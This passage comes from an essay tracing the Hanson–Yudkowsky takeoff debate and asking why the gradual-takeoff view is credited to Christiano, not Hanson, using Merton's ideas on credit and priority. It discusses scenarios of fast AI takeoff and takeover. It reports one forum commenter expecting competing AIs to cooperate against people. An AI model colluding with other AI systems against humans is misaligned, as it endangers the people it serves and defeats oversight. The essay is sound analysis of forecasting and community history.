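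Davis also criticised Hanson, who had predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, and had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Large language models learn from ordinary writing, and were built without Cyc. This counts against Hanson's view that AI would consist of many specialised parts, which was his explanation for why progress would come in small steps. He may still have been right that progress would be gradual, though partly for the wrong reasons.

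### Garfinkel's hedged defence

Garfinkel sided with Hanson a month after Jotto999's essay, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He was discussing whether people should trust Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, and he admitted choosing examples that counted against Yudkowsky, including the debate with Hanson. He thought Yudkowsky had taken very extreme positions in that debate on weak grounds, such as how little computer storage the human genome needs. To Garfinkel, Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content seemed to fit the following decade better.

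To show how extreme Yudkowsky's forecast was, Garfinkel cited an exchange in which Hanson asked Yudkowsky about output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right unless it referred to the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel put this answer in a footnote and rightly said the forecast was still very extreme. But given that answer, a few years of visible build-up would not by themselves refute Yudkowsky.

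Garfinkel qualified his praise for Hanson in other footnotes. He called Cyc a clear dead end, wrote that Hanson had not foreseen anything like deep learning, and thought Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable in some other respects. He had also not read the debate in a few years. Garfinkel later said he mostly did not want to defend the view that Hanson had performed very well. He also said Hanson had put too much weight on AI having lots of separate modules.

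Some readers thought even this went too far. One was amazed that anyone could see ten years of deep learning as a strong vindication of Hanson. Another wrote that the prediction of a sudden, local leap still looked about right, and that the field had no consensus for continuous takeoff.

### "Increasingly silly"

In 2023 a LessWrong commenter said that much of the forum was solidly on Yudkowsky's side against Hanson. The commenter wrote that Hanson's views "seem increasingly silly as time goes on", though they had been much more plausible a decade earlier, and that the current debate was Yudkowsky against Christiano and Cotra.

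The commenter described their view as like Cotra's and Davidson's with different numbers. They expected AI to take slightly more than three years to go from doing 20% of research and development to doing all of it, and then to reach superintelligence within about six months, so they did not expect an overnight foom. They thought it plausible, with a probability of up to 80%, that there would be several competing groups, but they expected the AIs to cooperate against people in any case.

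One forum commenter expected a takeoff lasting years, probably with several competitors, but still thought Hanson had been wrong. The commenter's reasons were the rise of large general-purpose models and the shrinking time until AGI. Both count heavily against Hanson, but neither is about whether one project will leap ahead. The commenter was puzzled by Hanson's view on that point, recalling that he also expected a takeoff of only a couple of years and asking why he was so confident that its benefits would be widely spread.

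Hanson did little to change this impression. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a restatement of his position, quotes him as expecting the economy to enter a roughly decade-long transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it may double every few months or faster. He wrote this after the latest chatbots had appeared.

Yudkowsky had moved a little towards the gradualists. In 2021 he wrote that AI had needed even simpler designs than he had told Hanson it would, and that larger systems were quickly becoming more capable without any self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that the world would spend a while with interesting AI below superintelligence before a foom began. He counted the simplicity of the designs as a defeat for Hanson, but the period he now allowed for was the one Christiano had been arguing for.

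### Takeoff so far

As of late 2026, Christiano's test is undecided, because world output has not doubled over any recent four-year period, let alone within one year. It could still be passed quite soon, since the four years can include years of ordinary growth. If output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, growth of about 37% in each of the next two years would complete a doubling by the end of 2028.

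Ordinary economic growth so far is consistent with both sides, because Yudkowsky never expected much economic warning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, since a government can delay the cars but AI doesn't need its approval to cause a catastrophe.

Shorter timelines and faster research are evidence about the speed of AI progress, but they would be evidence of a local leap only if one laboratory were also pulling away from its competitors and keeping its lead.

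Some comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* discussed what might limit how fast AI takes off. One reader thought better algorithms had more potential to cause a foom than better hardware, because hardware always takes time to arrive. A shortage of chips for running models would also limit how much an AI could gain by copying itself, though at least one reader expected any shortage to be brief.

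Christiano addressed the question of a local leap more directly in his 2022 exchange with Habryka, in the comments on Jotto999's essay. He wrote that many labs had roughly equally good approaches and that none had got far ahead of the basic formula. He attributed most of the differences between them to how large a bet each was willing to make.

Habryka suggested that AI tools might let a small team overtake much larger competitors. Christiano answered that even if Codex, OpenAI's coding model, made a team three times as productive, that would be closer to Hanson's story than to Yudkowsky's. He thought the real gain was smaller, and companies were selling such tools instead of keeping them for their own use, which is how Hanson expected improvements to spread.

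A local leap could still happen if one of a few giant companies automated its research first and kept the results to itself. Christiano's answer becomes weaker whenever a company reserves its best system for its own researchers. If such a company did get far ahead of everyone else, Hanson would have been wrong about the main question, even though the company would be much larger than the team of nine people in Christiano's example.

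Hanson's predictions about timing have held up much worse than his argument about spread. Christiano wrote in 2022 that events had more or less falsified many of the short-term predictions that followed from Hanson's survey of specialists. That weakens Hanson's advice to wait, which relied on a long timeline. Safety researchers who expected gradual progress to leave them only a few years had good reason to turn to Christiano instead.

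## What the pattern of credit shows about how the community treats dissent

The texts that spread the idea of gradual takeoff did not name Hanson in their openings, though Christiano, Alexander and Yudkowsky all named him elsewhere. This could happen in a community that shuts out its critics or in a friendly one with careless habits. There are at least five possible explanations, and each implies different evidence in the record.

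| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Blog posts cite little, whoever is concerned | Other predecessors go unnamed too, including popular insiders |
| The idea was already common knowledge | Many people held it before 2018, and later writers credit nobody for it |
| The researchers reached it independently | Signs of separate reasoning, and an acknowledgement once they knew of the earlier work |
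| Hanson's argument came bundled with unpopular claims | Writers avoid him where his other views would get in the way, but treat the argument well when it stands alone |
| The community accepts an idea more readily from a trusted insider than from a critic | The same claim does better when an insider makes it, and people outside the community have no reason to leave the critic out |

Several of these could be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

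### Who else went unnamed

These writers did credit colleagues and identify opponents, but they mostly passed over those who had argued for the gradual view before them.

Christiano and Grace both left J. Storrs Hall, as well as Hanson, out of their openings, though Hall had argued against a rapid takeoff in 2007. Carl Shulman is a better comparison because he was a trusted insider. In a 2014 post, Christiano credited Hanson with two ideas and said he had picked up many of his points from Shulman. Four years later, he named neither of them in the opening of "Takeoff speeds". If he had left Hanson out for being a critic, he would probably have named Shulman. The comparison is imperfect because Hanson, unlike Shulman, had spent ten years arguing in public for the essay's main thesis.

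A similar omission occurred in a later dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies. Commenters told its author that the post repeated Scott Alexander's earlier piece for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the author had not seen. Alexander is among the best-known writers in this circle, so hostility is unlikely to explain the omission.

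In both cases, commenters supplied the missing name. Forum writers can be careless about sources because somebody will probably correct them, but only people who read the comments see the correction. This explains much of what happened to Hanson in 2018, but less of what happened in the years after, when people who had read the comments still wrote as if the argument began with Christiano.

### Absorbed or written over

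The sociologist Robert Merton, who helped found the sociology of science, used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where people absorb an idea so completely that they use it without citing anyone. Losing citations this way is a kind of success. Most physicists, for example, write E = mc² without citing Einstein.

Merton described a different process in *On the Shoulders of Giants* (1965), which he called the palimpsestic syndrome. Readers credit an idea to the recent author in whose work they first met it, and that author's name replaces the earlier author's. The term comes from palimpsests, parchments on which a later scribe has written over an earlier text.

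The credit for gradual takeoff is much closer to a palimpsest, where a later writer gets credit for an earlier writer's idea, than to obliteration, where nobody is cited at all. Later writers cite Christiano. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, takes one definition of takeoff from Bostrom's 2014 book and another from Christiano's 2018 essay. Those credits are correct, because Christiano did invent the doubling test. Readers go wrong when they extend his credit from the test to the whole gradual view, as a LessWrong member did in 2019 by asking why nobody had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts.

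The explanation from common knowledge also requires that many people already held the view, and among AI researchers in general, many did. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Bostrom himself helped to conduct in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day match people in most professions, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human within two years of doing so. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 19%. The median was 5% among the most-cited researchers and 15% among participants in AGI conferences. For thirty years instead of two, the overall median was 75%.

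However, the survey asked how fast machines would improve after reaching human level, while Hanson's main claim was about whether one project would leave the others behind. People can also doubt a fast takeoff without having a reason, whereas Hanson published one, drawn from research on how innovation usually proceeds.

Safety researchers in particular did not treat the gradual view as common knowledge. Christiano reported in 2018 that many of them strongly opposed it. A writer may leave out the source of an idea that everybody accepts, but that doesn't excuse leaving it out of an essay written to persuade a hostile audience.

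### Discoveries made more than once

Merton thought independent discovery was so common that only discoveries made once needed special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning that several people make them or would have made them. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made.

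Merton also pointed out that scientists hurry to publish because they expect someone else to make the same discovery first. John Hedley Brooke, a historian of science, gives the familiar example of Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached natural selection separately and nearly at the same time.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tested the claim using citation data from over 40 million journal articles. It looked for papers that had each displaced the same earlier reference, so that later authors cited the new work in its place, and counted them as versions of one discovery. Breakthroughs did tend to come in groups, as Merton had argued, but a few discoveries turned up far more often than his statistical model would allow. Papers that fill the same role may not be fully independent, however, since their authors may have talked to each other.

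The theory of multiple discovery has itself been discovered more than once. In an article on why scholars had resisted studying multiple discovery, Merton (1963) observed that people had repeatedly found the same facts and drawn the same hypothesis from them. He added that the point was not to ask "who said it first".

Gradual takeoff looks like an idea that people can reach independently, since Hall, Tyler, Hanson and Christiano reached it by different routes. This is good evidence that Christiano didn't need Hanson to reach it, but it doesn't explain why he didn't acknowledge Hanson in an essay he wrote when he already knew Hanson's view.

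In an earlier paper, from 1957, Merton argued that scientists' disputes over who came first have less to do with vanity than with the rules of science. Scientists give their findings away and get recognition in return, so withholding such an acknowledgement breaks the bargain. He also noticed that discoverers often stay out of the quarrel because they dislike pressing their own merits, and leave it to friends or bystanders who see a question of fairness. Hanson's silence about credit is therefore to be expected whether or not he felt wronged.

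The bargain is weaker among AI safety researchers than among academics. People at labs and nonprofits can build careers on useful writing without anyone counting citations, so a missing citation does less harm to whoever had the idea first, and writers have less reason to check whether they have missed one.

### Taking the argument out of the bundle

The unpopular claims in Hanson's bundle were mainly his views on brain emulations and his advice to wait. Christiano wrote that Hanson's detailed claims were a distraction, which comes close to saying that he left Hanson out because of the bundle.

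Open Philanthropy had presented the argument on its own nearly two years before "Takeoff speeds". *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) contains notes on a discussion on 20 April 2016 between Hanson, Holden Karnofsky and Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger about why Hanson doubted a hard takeoff. The notes mention neither emulations nor whether it was too early to work on AI risk.

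Hanson applied his argument about devices with many parts to the brain, which he thought contains many modules with different structures. He compared these modules to firms in the world economy. Google's advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry, but the gain was small compared with the rest of the world's output.

Hanson then argued that in prehistory, a group with an important innovation could sometimes gain a decisive advantage because others could neither copy it nor trade for its benefits. Early humans had such an advantage over other species. The people who first developed farming and industry gained a great deal, but others copied them or traded with them. He concluded that a hard takeoff requires an AI that can reach its goals without trading or cooperating with anyone in any field, which he considered unlikely.

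Open Philanthropy was not persuaded this settled the matter. Its staff thought a few more advances about as important as deep learning might solve most of the remaining problems. They thought such advances were more likely to let an AI quickly learn how to improve than to make it better at everything directly. The resulting system might be very complicated even though its learning methods were simple.

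That reply shows a problem with the idea of a bundle. The claim that intelligence has many separate parts was one of Hanson's premises, so a writer who dropped it would no longer be giving Hanson's argument. It was also one of the claims Christiano rejected, and large general-purpose models have since made it look less plausible.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah went through Hanson's views claim by claim in a special edition of his Alignment Newsletter, a few months after Hanson's 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He wrote that he agreed with "almost all of this", even though Hanson's case for waiting more or less implied that Shah shouldn't be doing his job.

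Shah objected to one of Hanson's claims, that the losses people suffer from employing a smarter agent tend to be bounded. He thought this "seems crazy" for perfectly rational agents. He also qualified Hanson's view of lumpiness. He suspected that humans can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing culture. When AI approaches human level in those abilities, the number of tasks at which it beats people will jump, even if the abilities have improved steadily.

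Shah grouped Hanson with Christiano, Adam Gleave and himself as researchers who found sudden jumps relatively unlikely. Evidently an insider could agree with Hanson in public, and reject parts of what he said, with few consequences. Shah didn't mention that Hanson had held this view longest, but he had little reason to in a summary of interviews.

Christiano's 2014 post is harder to reconcile with the bundle. He credited Hanson with two ideas, both from Hanson's strangest work, on an economy of emulations. If association with emulations had been enough to stop people from crediting Hanson, it should have stopped Christiano.

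### When the same idea has two owners

Robert Merton's best-known finding about credit is the Matthew effect, which he named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew promising more to those who already have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit. Merton wrote that this happens when scientists of unequal standing collaborate or independently make the same discovery.

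Margaret Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, looked at the other half of the verse, in which those with little lose even that. She collected cases of women scientists whom colleagues and historians had ignored or denied credit, and proposed calling this the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage.

The 1968 paper is a documented case of the effect it describes. Merton named Zuckerman in the text but published it alone. When he reprinted it in 1973, he wrote that he had relied on her study so heavily that the paper should have appeared under both their names. By then readers were citing it as his, and most still do, although anyone could see Zuckerman's part on the first page. Naming a source clearly doesn't guarantee that readers will remember it, so a sentence about Hanson at the top of "Takeoff speeds" might not have changed who got the credit.

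The effect fits Hanson's case only with some adjustment. By ordinary academic standards, Hanson was more eminent than Christiano in 2018. He was a professor with a book on the future of brain emulations, while Christiano was posting on a blog, so general fame should have favoured Hanson. Christiano had higher standing only among AI safety researchers.

The Matthew effect also requires that the people compared have done much the same work, a condition Merton repeated twenty years later in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. But Christiano came up with the doubling test and the answer to the comparison with chimpanzees himself, so some of his extra credit is for extra work.

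Giving more credit to the better-known person may be reasonable. Scientists usually regard the Matthew effect as a fault, but *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) proposes an explanation on which it is fair. That might also be true here. Hanson thought most safety work was premature, so his readers could suspect that he doubted foom because he wanted to dismiss the danger. Christiano was a trusted insider who was spending his career on the danger. When he also doubted foom, his readers got evidence, which Hanson couldn't have given them, that a person could accept gradual takeoff and still think the work urgent.

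This is the most plausible form of the claim that the community prefers insiders, and the reception of the two men gives it some support. The forum commenter who expected a takeoff lasting years still thought Hanson had been wrong, but because of his other views, such as his long timelines. The two explanations are hard to separate because Hanson's lack of urgency is both an unpopular claim and the main thing that makes him a critic.

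### Two other critics

Holden Karnofsky was once a critic too. In 2012, when he was known for co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell, he posted a long critique on LessWrong that advised against donating to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. One of his objections was that people could build a "tool AI", which would work out answers and show them to its users without acting on them. Yudkowsky published a reply that addressed Karnofsky by name, and people continued to associate the phrase "tool AI" with Karnofsky.

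The critique didn't make Karnofsky an outcast. Four years later, in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that the funder he led planned to make AI risk a major priority. This suggests that the community could listen to a critic, although it had special reasons to listen to Karnofsky, who advised donors, criticised a particular organisation that had to answer, and had given his idea a short name.

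Being answered by name also differs from being credited by people who adopt the idea, and Yudkowsky answered Hanson by name for years too. A fairer comparison is Drexler's 2019 report, which describes AI as a collection of services that need not be agents, an idea fairly close to Karnofsky's tools. Drexler named only Bostrom in the opening pages, not Hanson or Karnofsky, though Karnofsky by then led one of the field's main funders. Drexler may have owed Karnofsky no credit, since his own ideas about software services go back to the 1980s, but the case doesn't suggest that becoming an insider protects a critic's claim to credit.

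The other comparison comes from outside the community. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took nearly forty years to get much out of electric power because they first had to redesign their factories around it. The essay separates the invention of AI methods from their development into products and their adoption by users. Methods may improve suddenly, but the later stages have limits on how fast they can go. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

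The essay doesn't mention Hanson in its text, acknowledgements or references. Loyalty to safety researchers can't explain the omission, because the essay argues against their main worries. Hanson's lack of alarm can't explain it either, because the essay's writers shared it.

They may not have known his work, but they had read a fair amount of related literature. Their references include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, a LessWrong page on the "paperclip maximizer" and an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI. They also thank Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 discussions in which Yudkowsky kept bringing up Hanson. Like Christiano and Drexler, they cited the people they disagreed with but missed someone who had argued their side earlier.

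Narayanan and Kapoor believe that some version of their view is widely held but "has not been articulated explicitly", perhaps because it seems too obvious to those who hold it. That is a fair description of their position as a whole, which also covers policy and human control of AI. But Hanson clearly defended one part of it in 2008, the claim that AI will follow the economic pattern of earlier technologies. They would have little to credit him for in any case, since he expects an economy that eventually doubles in months or less and thinks the obstacle to a sudden leap lies more in innovation itself than in adoption.

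This comparison counts against the view that Hanson went uncredited because insiders sided with one another against him. Writers with no stake in the matter also failed to credit him, in a longer and more heavily referenced essay than any of Christiano's. But the comparison doesn't show that insiders treated Hanson fairly, since two groups can overlook the same person for different reasons.

### A grant and a joke about Hanson

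Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Hanson as well as interviewing him. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) records a grant of $277,435 over three years, including $12,910 added in 2017 to pay for his release from teaching. Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of software, with no single actor dominating, and to work out the social consequences. The funder hoped the research would lead to a book.

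The grant supported work on the very view at issue, and it came from an organisation that had just made AI risk a priority. The grant page describes Hanson as "a particularly original thinker" and calls *The Age of Em*, his book on emulations, thoughtful, though the staff disagreed with some of it. They were fairly confident that no other funder would support the project, and believed Hanson would turn to other research without the grant.

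The page also records that they did not necessarily consider his scenario the most likely one. Their main worry was that it might later look "foreseeably very unlikely" because advanced AI might differ greatly from other software. They funded a careful study of the scenario without accepting it. Still, they paid to free him from teaching, which people don't usually do for a critic they want to silence, and a grant costs much more than a citation. AI Impacts likewise published a full interview with Hanson on 13 November 2019, including his reasons for thinking that the field was working too early.

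The remark that "maybe everyone but Hanson" saw a serious risk was part of a forum user's warning against trusting the agreement among people who had engaged with the arguments. Out of context, it sounds like a way of dismissing the one person who disagreed.

The writer argued that people hear the case for AI risk in stages, and that those who find an early stage unconvincing lose interest and leave. If there are three stages and each convinces half the people who hear it, 125 of every 1,000 people who begin will reach the end, and all of them will believe the claim, whether or not it is true. The other 875 don't count as having engaged. The writer thought something similar happens in most social movements. Hanson is valuable in such a setting because he heard the whole case and remained unconvinced.

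Several people replied. One doubted the model because people who study a claim most deeply also see the weaker arguments for it and the counterarguments, so they should reject it if it is false. Another said that they had engaged with the main arguments and were still sceptical of them, and that plenty of people working on the problem were fairly optimistic too. They mentioned AI Impacts' interviews, including Hanson's. A third thought that most sceptics who had studied the matter expected humanity to survive, which is different from thinking the subject is not worth worrying about.

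Hanson fits that last description only loosely. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the podcaster Richard Hanania reports that Hanson puts the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%. Hanania also lists seven posts that Hanson wrote on such questions between 2009 and 2022. Hanson kept publishing and the other side kept interviewing him, so his views were heard. But others did not agree with him, and when they later came to accept part of his view, he did not get credit for it.

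### What one case can say about groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" in the 1970s for groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives. By that definition, what matters is whether safety researchers considered Hanson's arguments before they rejected or adopted them. Citations alone don't establish this, because a group can study a critic's idea closely and take it without credit, or cite him without thinking about what he said.

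The missing citations are weak evidence even about openness. Suppose a closed group would leave out the critic's name 90% of the time and an open but careless group 70% of the time. These figures are invented, but the comparisons with Shulman, Alexander and *AI as Normal Technology* suggest that carelessness alone produces many omissions. Someone who first thought the two kinds of group equally likely should raise the chance of a closed group from 50% to only about 56% after seeing one omission. Six omissions by people who read and linked to each other are much weaker evidence than six independent ones.

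The delay might be better evidence of how the community treats dissent than the citations are. Hanson had published his case by 2008, and MIRI had reprinted it in a book by 2013, but opinion moved visibly only after 2018. If the argument was as good at the start as at the end, the community lost most of a decade. But both the argument and AI changed in the meantime. Researchers in 2018 could look at six years of deep learning, and Christiano's version of the argument left out the premise about many separate modules that had given them reason to doubt Hanson. The community may have been waiting for a better version of the argument rather than refusing to think about it.

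Cases like this are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about a critic who went uncited than one who was properly credited. To learn whether AI safety researchers treat dissenters worse than colleagues, one would have to list the questions on which researchers in the field have changed their minds, find out who first argued for each new view, and compare how often critics and insiders got the credit in the same kinds of text.
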